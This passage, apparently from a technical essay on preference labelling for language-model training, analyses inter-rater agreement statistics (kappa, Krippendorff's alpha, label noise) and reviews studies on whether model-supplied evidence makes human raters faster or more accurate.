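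Some briefs were a passage from Wikipedia, and others were the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages about the people and things named in the claim. The most elaborate briefs broke the claim into about three questions and answered each with an extract from the web. Either a model wrote these questions and answers, or people did after reading the professional fact-check.

Paid crowdworkers judged 500 claims with each kind of help, and the researchers repeated the study three times. Briefs reduced the average time from 8.8 minutes to about 7, including reading the brief and writing the explanation. Question-and-answer briefs also made crowdworkers' verdicts 10% more accurate. A single Wikipedia passage, the closest equivalent to a GopherCite quotation, did not improve accuracy over the search bar alone.

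Fan and colleagues also tested graduate students who had volunteered because fact-checking interested them. The students judged 100 claims and spent about twice as long on each as the crowdworkers did. Question-and-answer briefs made the students about 20% faster and 4% more accurate. Their accuracy improved less than the crowdworkers' did, perhaps because careful people would have found much of the information anyway.

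So far this looks like easier checking. But Fan and colleagues also recorded whether people used the search bar, and found that about 45% of crowdworkers who received a human-written brief never did. They submitted a verdict on the strength of the brief alone, even though accuracy was lower without a search. Part of the time saved therefore came from checking less. (The people who skipped the search may have been less careful in other ways too, so the missing search need not account for all of their extra mistakes.)

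In the brief for the Ninth Circuit claim, one extract put the median reversal rate for federal circuits at about 70%. Another put the Ninth Circuit's rate at 2.5 per thousand decisions, the highest in the country. The two figures are so far apart that they must be proportions of different totals. Someone who noticed only one of them could miss this, and might accept the claim because of the 70% or reject it because of the 2.5 per thousand. The brief does not explain what each figure counts, so the reader has to find out.

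Fan and colleagues' result shows that some people may be checking less even when the group is faster and more accurate on average. A brief can help people who would otherwise have searched badly, while others use it as a reason not to search at all, and the average combines both groups. The risk is probably greater with answers like WebGPT's, because the model that wrote the answer also chose the evidence. The briefs came from a process with no incentive to favour either verdict on the claim, although the model that wrote some of them could still make mistakes.

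The time that evidence would save on a preference label is harder to estimate. A rater who compares two answers may have twice as much evidence to check, but can also take legitimate shortcuts. Checking a claim once may be enough if both answers make it, and a rater has little reason to examine the quotations in an answer that is plainly off topic. Some of the work has nothing to do with evidence, such as deciding which answer is clearer or more useful.

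Suppose a WebGPT rater spends four of the 10 minutes per comparison matching claims with extracts, and the other six reading and weighing the answers. Highlights that halved the matching time would save two minutes, a fifth of the total, while skipping the matching would save four. If a rater who used the highlights and one who skipped the matching chose the same answer, only a record of what they had opened or marked could show which of them had checked the evidence.

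## How is agreement between raters measured?

Developers need to measure a label's quality to know whether it is worth the time it takes. They usually start with agreement between raters because they can measure it without an answer key. They give the same comparisons to two or more raters and count how often the raters make the same choice.

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same label. Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one rater called a tie and the other chose one of the answers. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers and give the same label on 60, one calls a tie while the other chooses an answer on 20, and they choose opposite answers on the remaining 20. Their agreement rate is (60 + 10)/100, or 70%.

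The half credit means raters gain nothing by calling everything a tie. A rater who does so will score 50% against a partner who always chooses, the same as they could expect from tossing a coin. Other rules give different figures for the same two raters. The last two rows of this table assume both raters called a tie on 8 of the 60 pairs with identical labels.

| Rule | Calculation | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
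| Count only identical labels | 60/100 | 60% |
| Count a tie against a choice as half | 70/100 | 70% |
| Count a tie against a choice as full agreement | 80/100 | 80% |
| Leave out every comparison with a tie | 52/72 | 72% |
| Forbid ties, so that raters guess instead | 66/100 (expected) | 66% |

An agreement rate means little unless the researchers also state how they handled ties. Menick and colleagues left out ties when they tested candidates for GopherCite's pool of raters. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an early Anthropic project that used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not record a tie.

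An agreement rate is less precise when it is based on fewer comparisons. With 100 comparisons and an observed rate of about 70%, the 95% margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way.

### Allowing for chance

Two people who label at random will still agree on some pairs. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), explain the standard correction. Take the observed agreement, subtract the agreement expected by chance, and divide by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

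kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters, the chance figure comes from how often each rater used each label. Here is an example with 100 pairs and no ties:

| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1 chose A | 40 | 14 | 54 |
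| Rater 1 chose B | 13 | 33 | 46 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

The raters agree on 40 + 33 = 73 pairs. If they had labelled at random with the same frequencies, they would both have chosen A with probability 0.54 × 0.53 and both chosen B with probability 0.46 × 0.47. These add up to about 0.50, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or about 0.46.

Now suppose the raters still agree on 73% of pairs, but each chooses A 80% of the time. Chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.05/0.32, or about 0.16. An example with 200 pairs makes the reason clearer. Both raters choose A on 133 pairs, both choose B on 13, and they split on 54. On the 67 pairs where at least one rater chooses B, they agree less than a fifth of the time.

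In preference data, software can avoid this kind of skew by shuffling the answers, since neither position should then win much more often than the other. The skew is harder to avoid with yes/no questions. For example, most answers from a good model are plausible, so raters asked whether an answer is plausible will usually say yes. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Two raters would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

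Careful raters can have a low kappa on skewed data. If nearly all the answers really are plausible, the raters have few chances to show that they can recognise an implausible one. *Clinical Scores in Veterinary Medicine* describes high raw agreement with a kappa near zero as a known paradox, and mentions Gwet's agreement coefficients as an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently. For the skewed example above, Gwet's simplest coefficient is about 0.60, compared with a kappa of 0.16. It makes sense to publish the raw agreement rate and the label frequencies with any coefficient, so that readers can see where the difference comes from.

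Fixed thresholds for agreement coefficients are unreliable. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch counts values above 0.6 as "substantial" agreement. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, warn against relying on such cut-offs because the coefficients depend heavily on how common each category is.

### More than two raters

Projects often use three or more raters per comparison, and the raters may change from one comparison to the next. Fleiss' kappa allows for this by measuring agreement between pairs of raters. When three raters split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the agreement on that comparison is 1/3. If three raters are unanimous on 60 comparisons and split on 40, their average agreement is 0.60 + 0.40/3, or about 73%. If they chose A and B equally often overall, Fleiss' kappa is about 0.47. A majority vote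 would give each of the 100 comparisons a single label, which would hide the disagreement on 40 of them.

Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled together, so it doesn't require a record of who gave which label. But it does require the same number of labels for every comparison. Krippendorff's alpha has no such requirement. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

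alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can also count some disagreements more heavily than others, which is useful for scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better". A weighted version of Cohen's kappa does the same for two raters. If one rater calling a tie while the other picks an answer counts as half a disagreement, weighted kappa is WebGPT's rule corrected for chance. For the two raters who agreed on 70%, it is about 0.38, assuming they used A and B equally often and called ties equally often. Artstein and Poesio point out that the choice of weights can change the value for the same labels.

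| Measure | Number of raters | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement rate | Two, or an average over pairs | Always, with the rule for ties |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | The same two people judge every comparison |
| Weighted kappa | Two | As above, but some disagreements are worse than others |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | Every comparison has the same number of labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Some labels are missing, or the scale is graded |

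Zapf and colleagues tested Fleiss' kappa and alpha on simulated labels. With complete data, the two were practically identical. The researchers then deleted half of the labels at random. In a case with five raters, two categories and 100 items, Fleiss' kappa was about 26% too low, while alpha was within 1% of the true value. To calculate Fleiss' kappa, the researchers had to discard every item that lacked a label, which left only about three items in 100.

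The labels were missing at random in this test. If raters instead skip the comparisons they find difficult, the remaining ones are easier, and alpha can't correct for that.

Zapf and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap to estimate the coefficient's margin of error. This involves drawing a new sample of items from the original ones, with repeats allowed, recalculating the coefficient, and doing this many times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. Each draw should keep all the labels for an item together, since they are not independent.

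### From agreement to useful labels

To work out what agreement is worth for training, we need an assumption about why raters disagree. The simplest is that every pair has a right label, A or B, that a careful and well-informed rater would give. Each rater gives the wrong one with probability e, and one rater's mistakes don't make another's more likely. Two raters then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

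a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

If two raters choose between two answers and err independently at the same rate, they agree 82% of the time when that rate is 10% and 62.5% of the time when it is 25%. An agreement rate of 73% implies an error rate of about 16%.

The next step is to see how errors affect the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the right label is A with probability p = sigmoid(d), where d is the gap between the two scores. If raters reverse the right label with probability e, the share of recorded labels that favour A is:

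q = e + (1 − 2e)p

When the gap is close to zero, p rises by about 0.25 for each extra point, while q rises by only (1 − 2e) × 0.25. The errors make the recorded labels less sensitive to the gap, but they don't reduce the random variation in the labels, since about half favour A either way. Statisticians measure the information in a label as the square of this sensitivity divided by the variance. The information therefore shrinks by (1 − 2e)², which we can write in terms of agreement:

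(1 − 2e)² = 1 − 4e(1 − e) = 2a − 1

At 73% agreement, a label on a closely matched pair carries 0.46 times as much information as an error-free label, so a developer needs about 2.2 labels to replace each error-free one. At 50% agreement, the labels carry no information. When there are no ties and A and B are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and kappa also equals 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate, which is why kappa was 0.46 in the first example.

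Rater errors lose more information when one answer is clearly better. If the right label is A with probability 0.9, a 16% error rate leaves only about 23% of the information. But raters probably make fewer errors on such pairs, and a single error rate doesn't reflect that.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reach the same factor by a more general route. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains the answering model on preference labels without a separate reward model, and assume that a fixed share of labels is reversed at random. They correct the training penalty for these reversals and prove that the resulting error is at most of the order of

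(1 / (1 − 2e)) × √(number of parameters / number of labels)

To offset the first term, the number of labels has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may grow more slowly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization (2026)* uses simulated data to test a method that gives suspect labels less weight. The relative error was 0.285 with 20% of labels reversed and 0.612 with 40% reversed, so it roughly doubled while the term 1/(1 − 2e) tripled.

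The weakest part of the derivation is the assumption that every pair has one right label. Careful raters can reasonably disagree when two answers are almost equally good. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization (2026)* simulated 300,000 labels using the Bradley–Terry rule, and 33.6% differed from the labels they would have had without the random element. Because no human raters were involved, carelessness can't explain the difference. Low agreement may therefore mean only that the answers in a batch are closely matched, which is another reason to test evidence on the same pairs of answers.

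### Information per hour

If a label takes t minutes and the agreement rate is a, an hour of a rater's time produces the equivalent of (60/t) × (2a − 1) error-free labels. At WebGPT's average of 10 minutes per label and an agreement rate of 73%, that is 6 × 0.46, or about 2.8 such labels per hour.

If evidence raises agreement from 62.5% to 73%, the information in each label rises from 0.25 to 0.46. Raters could then take up to 84% longer per comparison and still produce at least as much information per hour as they would without the evidence. Evidence that saves a fifth of the time but leaves agreement unchanged produces 25% more information per hour.

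The calculation covers only raters' time, not the cost of generating the answers or finding the evidence. It also uses agreement as a sign that raters are right.

### When raters make the same mistakes

Evidence gives raters a shared reason for their choices, and that reason may be bad. If a quotation leaves out an important qualification, the raters who read it are likely to make the same mistake. Their errors are then no longer independent, even if they never discuss the answers.

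An invented example shows how much this matters. Without evidence, raters choose the right answer 75% of the time, with independent errors, so they agree on 62.5% of pairs. With evidence, they do better on most questions and much worse on a few:

| Evidence | Share of questions | Accuracy | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Misleading | 10% | 20% | 68% |
| All questions | 100% | 83% | 80.6% |

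With evidence, raters are right 83% of the time, but applying the formula for independent errors to their agreement rate of 80.6% gives an accuracy of 89%. The formula therefore overstates the improvement from evidence, which is 8 percentage points rather than 14. On the questions with misleading evidence, raters agree 68% of the time, which is more often than they did without evidence, although most of them are now wrong.

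Two raters agree more often than the formula predicts whenever the error rate varies between questions. The excess is twice the variance of the error rate. In this example the average error rate is 17%, which would give agreement of about 71.8% if it were the same for every question. The variance adds the other 8.8 points.

The overestimate also inflates estimates of information per hour. Suppose a comparison takes 6 minutes without evidence and 10 minutes with it. Without evidence, an hour yields the equivalent of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 error-free labels. With evidence, the estimate based on the agreement rate is 6 × 0.61, or about 3.7, a gain of nearly half. But with the true average error rate of 17%, the figure is 6 × 0.66², or about 2.6, which removes almost all of the apparent gain. Even this small gain assumes that the reward model can't distinguish the questions with misleading evidence.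 If it can, it may learn to prefer the wrong answer on those questions.

Adding raters doesn't solve the problem, because they will mostly make the same mistake. This table gives the accuracy of a majority vote in the same example:

| Raters per question | Without evidence | With evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 83% |
| 3 | 84% | 89% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% |
| 7 | 93% | 90% |

With evidence, the majority can never be right on much more than 90% of questions, because it is nearly always wrong on the other 10%. Without evidence, accuracy keeps rising as raters are added, because their separate mistakes cancel out. Real raters without evidence would do less well than this, since many share the same misconceptions. Still, the table shows that evidence could be a good choice for a project with one label per question and a poor one for a project with seven.

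None of the usual coefficients can reveal whether raters agree because they share a bias. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that Krippendorff's alpha and the kappa measures don't distinguish systematic bias from random effects. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses whose accounts match but are both wrong because the witnesses share a prejudice.

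AI systems that judge answers have the same weakness, because many learned from similar data and favour long answers or answers in a particular position. *JABER (2026)* proposes a way to check labels when the judges may share a bias. It estimates two probabilities together, that a label is correct and that the judges share a persistent bias, and updates both as new judgements come in. This is a sound way to treat agreement, but the estimate depends on an assumption about how often judges are biased.

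### Comparing raters with experts

The obvious remedy is to compare raters with someone who knows the answer. If the expert is always right, agreement with the expert is simply the rater's accuracy. Experts also make mistakes, though. If the rater is wrong at rate e and the expert at rate x, and their mistakes are independent, then:

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2x)

A rater who is right 80% of the time agrees with an expert who is right 90% of the time on only 74% of pairs. The agreement rate understates the rater's accuracy because a correct judgement by the rater counts as a disagreement when the expert is wrong.

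WebGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons and with the researchers on 74%. If errors were independent, the contractors would be right about 84% of the time and the researchers about 85%. These estimates are rough, because the overall rating was partly a matter of taste and Nakano and colleagues counted ties as half. But they suggest that agreement with the researchers was not a much stricter test than agreement between contractors.

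With three raters, it is possible to estimate each one's accuracy without an expert. Suppose that Ann and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ann and Cem on 66%, and Ben and Cem on 62%. The same formula applies to each pair of people, which gives three equations with three unknowns. For Ann:

(1 − 2e)² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So 1 − 2e is 0.8, and Ann is right 90% of the time. Similar calculations give 80% for Ben and 70% for Cem. The agreement rates would be the same if the three were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so we also have to assume they do better than chance.

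This is a simple case of a model that Dawid and Skene introduced in the late 1970s. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels (2024)* describes the full version, which estimates how often each rater gives each label for each true answer. Its key assumption is that raters' labels are independent of one another given the true answer. Misleading evidence breaks this assumption, and the model then tends to treat raters who believe the evidence as accurate and those who reject it as unreliable, because the latter disagree with the majority.

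Experts can also be misled by the evidence a model supplies if they see only what the raters see. A proper reference judgement requires either someone who looks for evidence independently or a question whose answer is already known.

### Would the same rater choose the same answer again?

Two raters may disagree because they want different things from an answer, or because one wasn't paying much attention. Asking each rater to judge the same answers twice helps to separate these explanations. If raters agree with their own earlier labels 95% of the time but with one another only 73% of the time, most of the disagreement reflects stable differences in taste, knowledge or habits. If they agree with themselves only 73% of the time, careless or arbitrary choices could account for all of it. The second rating has to come long enough after the first that raters don't just repeat a choice they remember.

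Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored a model's replies, the researchers found 683 cases in which the same person had scored nearly identical material more than once. In 136 of these, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

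In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a request was on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. People's scores for the two versions were within 15 points in 70.8% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

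These are scores for single items, and many of the judgements concern values or small talk. People rarely have strong views on, for example, how good a greeting is. Raters have more to go on when they choose between two factual answers with quotations, so their labels may well be more stable. We don't know whether they are, because the WebGPT and GopherCite studies do not report repeat labels from the same rater.

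Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency is not random. In PluriHarms, people who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than those who were less consistent. Leaving out the less consistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were random error around a shared view, the two groups should have had about the same average score.

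Part of this difference may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high scores and consistency tend to go together. Leaving out inconsistent raters could therefore remove people with moderate views as well as careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Repeat labels also cannot show whether raters understood the task as intended. A GopherCite rater who thinks "supported" means "on the same topic" will label consistently but answer the wrong question.

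### Scores or choices?

The form of the question also affects agreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 computer science students to judge 720 pairs of replies from a dataset released by Anthropic, with two students judging each pair. Each student scored replies one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion, compared the same replies in pairs and chose one or "no preference". The researchers converted the scores into preferences by treating the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one.

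| Comparison | Identical labels | Identical, or at least one tie | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two students, from scores | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
| Two students, from choices | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| Same student, scores against choices | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

Choices look more reliable than scores if we count only identical labels, but less reliable if we count ties as agreement, because two replies often receive the same score. WebGPT's half-credit rule gives 70% for both formats, midway between the figures from the other two methods. This supports Dsouza and Kovatchev's conclusion that neither format produces clearly better agreement, contrary to the common belief that choices are easier to make consistently.

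When the same student judged the same replies in both formats, the labels matched 60% of the time, or 74% with half credit for ties. Two different students using the same format agreed almost as often. Some of the disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency, since no student judged the same replies twice in the same format.

The students also disagreed about different replies in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a case ambiguous if two students' labels were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous cases in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the cases were identical. A comparison that looks inherently difficult may therefore be difficult in only one format.

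Leaving out the ambiguous cases raised the kappa for choices from 0.40 to 0.64. The increase is partly circular, because removing the largest disagreements is bound to raise agreement on the remaining cases. The study also deliberately left "quality" undefined and showed raters no evidence with the replies. Detailed instructions like those used for WebGPT might make the format matter less.

### Separating the raters from the questions

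An overall coefficient combines difficult questions, unusual raters and the effect of the evidence into one number. Artstein, in a chapter of his own, warns that such figures can hide these sources of variation. A mixed-effects model estimates them separately. If researchers know which answer is right, they can model the chance that a rater chooses it:

log-odds of a right choice = b + c × evidence + rater + question

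Here "evidence" is 1 if the rater saw it and 0 if not, so c is its average effect. The "rater" term is higher for people who do well on most questions, and the "question" term is higher for questions most people get right. The model treats both as random draws from a wider population and estimates how much each varies. This also prevents researchers from overstating their certainty, because 600 labels from 12 raters each judging 50 questions contain much less information than 600 labels from different people on different questions.

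Ghafouri and colleagues used a model of this kind to look for the causes of inconsistency in PluriHarms. They allowed for variation between people and between themes, then added people's demographics, politics, psychological traits and behaviour. These characteristics explained little or none of the variation, although the study can't rule out small effects, so developers would struggle to use them to screen out inconsistent raters.

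The model above needs one more term when it is used to study evidence, because the effect of evidence can differ between questions. In the invented example, good evidence raises the log-odds of a right choice by about 1.1, and misleading evidence lowers them by about 2.5. The average effect is a rise of about 0.7, which makes the evidence look clearly helpful. Researchers would see that the effect ranges from helpful to harmful only if the model let it vary by question. To estimate that variation, they need several raters on each question, both with and without the evidence.

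## Does evidence make labels more consistent and more accurate?

Nakano and colleagues expected references to make WebGPT's labels less noisy. When contractors could see the references, they agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. The account of the data collection gives no agreement rates for the same comparisons without references, so we can't tell whether the references helped.

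The nearest comparison is with Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who compared replies without evidence. They agreed 70% of the time under the same half-credit rule for ties, even though their instructions left "quality" undefined. The three-point gap between this result and WebGPT's is too small to interpret, because WebGPT's figures come from only about 100 shared comparisons.

The two projects also differ in ways that could easily produce or hide such a gap. WebGPT screened and trained its raters and gave them detailed instructions, which should have raised agreement. But they compared paragraph-length answers full of facts, which may be harder to agree on than the replies the students saw.

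Instructions alone can have a large effect on how much raters agree. Glaese and colleagues asked people to provoke an early, untrained version of Sparrow into saying something harmful, and had two raters independently judge each conversation. Raters agreed more on whether the system had broken any of several specific rules, such as one against making threats (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53), than on whether it had broken a single general rule about harm in the same conversations (0.37). These judgements did not involve evidence, but they show how much agreement can improve when raters answer narrower questions. WebGPT's seven-step procedure may have had a similar effect.

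### How consistent were GopherCite's raters?

Menick and colleagues admitted people to GopherCite's main pool of raters if they agreed with the researchers often enough. This test didn't measure how often the raters agreed with one another. But about three-quarters of the first 100 candidates failed it although they could all see the quotations, so seeing the evidence was not enough to make most of them label as the researchers did.

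Two published evaluations of GopherCite give a rough idea of how stable raters' verdicts are. Menick and colleagues tested their best version on 121 questions that needed an explanation, and raters judged 66.9% of its answers both plausible and supported. Glaese and colleagues later used the same procedure to test the same version on 121 questions from the same test set and got 59%. Each figure has a 90% margin of error of about seven points, so the difference could be chance. Even so, a gap of a few points between two systems is weak evidence of a real difference if different people rated them.

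Sparrow's raters were sometimes inconsistent about whether a reply needed evidence. Before seeing a reply, they said whether it would need evidence from the internet. In about 7% of 631 cases, they wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none. After reading the reply, they decided in 51% of those cases that evidence would not have been useful. That is partly reasonable, since they had learned something new. The remaining cases included simple labelling mistakes, poor search results, and medical questions that Sparrow had rightly declined to answer.

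### The same answer with different evidence

Menick and colleagues also ran an evaluation that comes closer to an experiment on evidence. They took 115 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset in which annotators had recorded a short correct answer and the Wikipedia passage that establishes it, and changed the evidence while keeping the answer the same.

| Evidence shown with the correct answer | Judged plausible and supported |
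| --- | --- |
| Passage chosen by the dataset's annotators | 83.5% |
| Sentence with wording closest to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| Random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

The raters clearly read the evidence, because the random sentence would have done much better if they had ticked "supported" whenever an answer sounded right or came with a quotation. Even when the evidence was the annotators' passage, raters left at least one box unticked for about one answer in six. Some of those may be rater errors, but a passage can satisfy an annotator and still leave out something a stricter reader wants.

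These labels seem fairly accurate as judgements of whether the evidence supports the answer. But if the developers want them to record whether the answer is true, most of the verdicts on the random sentences would be wrong, because the answers were correct.

Evidence changed preference labels too. Raters compared two versions of the same answer, one with the annotators' passage and one with the sentence that had the closest wording. They preferred the closest-wording version only 34.5% of the time, counting ties as half. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a reward model fitted to these choices would score the answer about 0.64 points higher with the annotators' passage. This preference is useful for training a system that has to quote good evidence, but a developer who wanted the labels to reflect only the truth of the answers would have to treat all of it as noise.

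### Did Sparrow's evidence make its answers more correct?

Glaese and colleagues checked the facts in 200 conversations in which people asked factual questions and follow-ups. Half were with Sparrow and half with an untrained baseline that never searched. Some of the researchers first judged each reply from general knowledge and outside sources, ignoring any evidence that came with it, and then rated the evidence.

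They left out replies that made no factual claims and those they were unsure about. Of the rest, they rated 63% of Sparrow's replies as fully true, compared with 44% of the baseline's. They rated around 80% of Sparrow's replies as either fully or mostly true.

This result measures the accuracy of Sparrow's answers, not of the raters' labels. Sparrow could draw on search results, was trained with reinforcement learning, and picked its best reply from eight candidates. Any of these could have made its answers more accurate, even if seeing the evidence hadn't helped the raters whose labels trained it.

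The people who held the conversations also rated Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for the baseline. Trust and correctness rose together on average. But the accuracy of labels depends on whether people trusted Sparrow in the particular conversations where it was right, which the averages don't show.

### Fact-checking with and without the model's evidence

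A better test has assisted and unassisted raters judge the same claims, then compares their verdicts with a trusted judgement of each claim. Some of the timed experiments did this. Eisenstein and colleagues found that highlighting slightly improved raters' verdicts, and Fan and colleagues found that briefs slightly improved verdicts on claims about public affairs.

The most detailed study of this kind is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini model gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the reference. The researchers also trained a version of Gemini to check sentences by searching the web, selecting word-for-word quotations, reasoning about each claim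 and giving a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that gave the same verdict.

Overall, the AI checker was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual raters without its help were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore wanted to let the checker decide the sentences it was more confident about and leave these 280 to people. They also wanted to know whether people would label the 280 more accurately if they could see some of the checker's work.

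They split raters into ten separate groups, with about 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the checker's output. Everybody could search the web. These are the results for five of the groups on the 280 difficult sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy | p-value against no help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 67.3% | – |
| Search results | 68.7% | 0.61 |
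| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 0.023 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | above 0.22 |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | 64.9% | 0.37 |

Of the forms of help, only quotations without reasoning or a verdict produced a statistically significant improvement. The gain was six percentage points, or about 0.31 in log-odds, close to the 0.24 that Eisenstein and colleagues found for highlighting.

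This result is easy to overinterpret. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with the unaided group, so one p-value of 0.023 would not be very surprising even if none of them helped. A standard correction for nine comparisons would require a value below about 0.006. The difference between quotations and plain search results was not significant. One chart caption gives the unaided group's accuracy as 69.3%, which would cut the gain to four points, although 67.3% fits the published statistical model better.

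A further experiment gave weaker evidence of the same effect. Jain and colleagues offered new groups of raters a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Raters with quotations were right 72.4% of the time and raters without help 68.9%, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.35). Together, the two comparisons suggest a real but modest benefit.

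The scoring may account for a little of the improvement. The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so quotations could raise the score by making raters more willing to choose a definite label. They also counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate", so a rater could get credit for rejecting a false sentence without establishing that it was false.

### Did raters with evidence make the same mistakes?

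A majority vote can help to show whether evidence led raters into shared errors, since voting removes only separate ones.

Jain and colleagues gave the search results and quotations to another 264 raters to get more ratings per sentence. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Unaided raters happened to have the same individual accuracy on the full set of sentences, but voting raised it only to 80.6%. If five raters with this accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Raters therefore shared some of their mistakes in both cases, and no more so with evidence than without it.

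The two sets of sentences were different, so this is only a rough comparison. It is still mildly reassuring. The quotations came from a checker that searched for evidence on both sides, however, and a model that wants its own answer to win would have less reason to do that. (Whether raters did worse when the checker itself was wrong is a separate matter.)

The combined system, in which the AI checker rated the sentences it was confident about and human raters voted on the rest, was also more accurate overall when the raters had quotations (91.3%) than when they were unaided (89.3%). This comparison may overstate the benefit of quotations, because people who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join the later one and may have improved with practice.

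### What happened when raters had more practice?

A third wave of experiments gives good reason to suspect that raters improved with practice. Unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of individual ratings across the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Quotations no longer produced a significant improvement on the difficult sentences (p = 0.65).

Jain and colleagues attribute the higher baseline to practice, which is plausible, but the raters also worked more slowly. They averaged 13 ratings an hour across the four experiments in this wave, compared with 25 in the first wave. Someone who spends twice as long on a sentence may find the relevant passage without help. Weaker raters may also have dropped out between waves.

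Whatever the cause, the unaided raters' accuracy rose more between waves than quotations had raised it earlier. A developer with a stable team of skilled raters may therefore get little extra accuracy from model-supplied evidence, at least for single sentences, though they might still value the time it saves. A developer who relies on new raters has more to gain from the evidence.

### What would this mean for a preference label?

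Jain and colleagues measured accuracy on one sentence at a time and did not ask anyone to compare answers. Some simple assumptions give an idea of what their result would mean for a comparison. Suppose that two answers are equally good except that one contains a true sentence and the other a false one. The rater judges both sentences, chooses the answer whose sentence seems true, and guesses if both get the same verdict. If the rater judges true and false sentences equally well, with accuracy p, and the errors are independent, then:

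P(right choice) = p² + p(1 − p) = p

The p² is the chance of judging both sentences correctly. The rater gets exactly one right with probability 2p(1 − p) and then guesses correctly half the time, which gives the other term, p(1 − p).

A gain from 67.3% to 73.3% on single sentences would therefore produce the same gain in preference labels. The best-fitting gap between the two reward scores would grow from about 0.7 to 1.0. Each label would carry about 1.8 times as much information by the earlier formula for labels with errors, or 1.4 times using the smaller gain from the experiment with bonuses.

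This effect would be smaller in real comparisons, because most answers contain many claims and raters also care about clarity and completeness. This calculation also uses the sentences that the AI checker found hardest, and raters have less room to improve on easy ones.

### Agreement can rise because people defer

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, studied how seeing a model's verdict first affects people's own verdicts. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, organises shared tests of search systems. In the 2024 RAG track, 45 competing systems answered questions by retrieving passages and citing them. Judges read each sentence of an answer with the first passage it cited and marked whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all.

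The judges labelled 22 questions without seeing a model's label and 14 others with the label from OpenAI's GPT-4o shown to them. They had the passage in both cases, so the study tests the effect of adding a verdict, not evidence.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa, from the published percentages | 0.33 | 0.57 |
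| GPT-4o says partial support, human says none | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o says full support, human says none | 5.9% | 6.3% |

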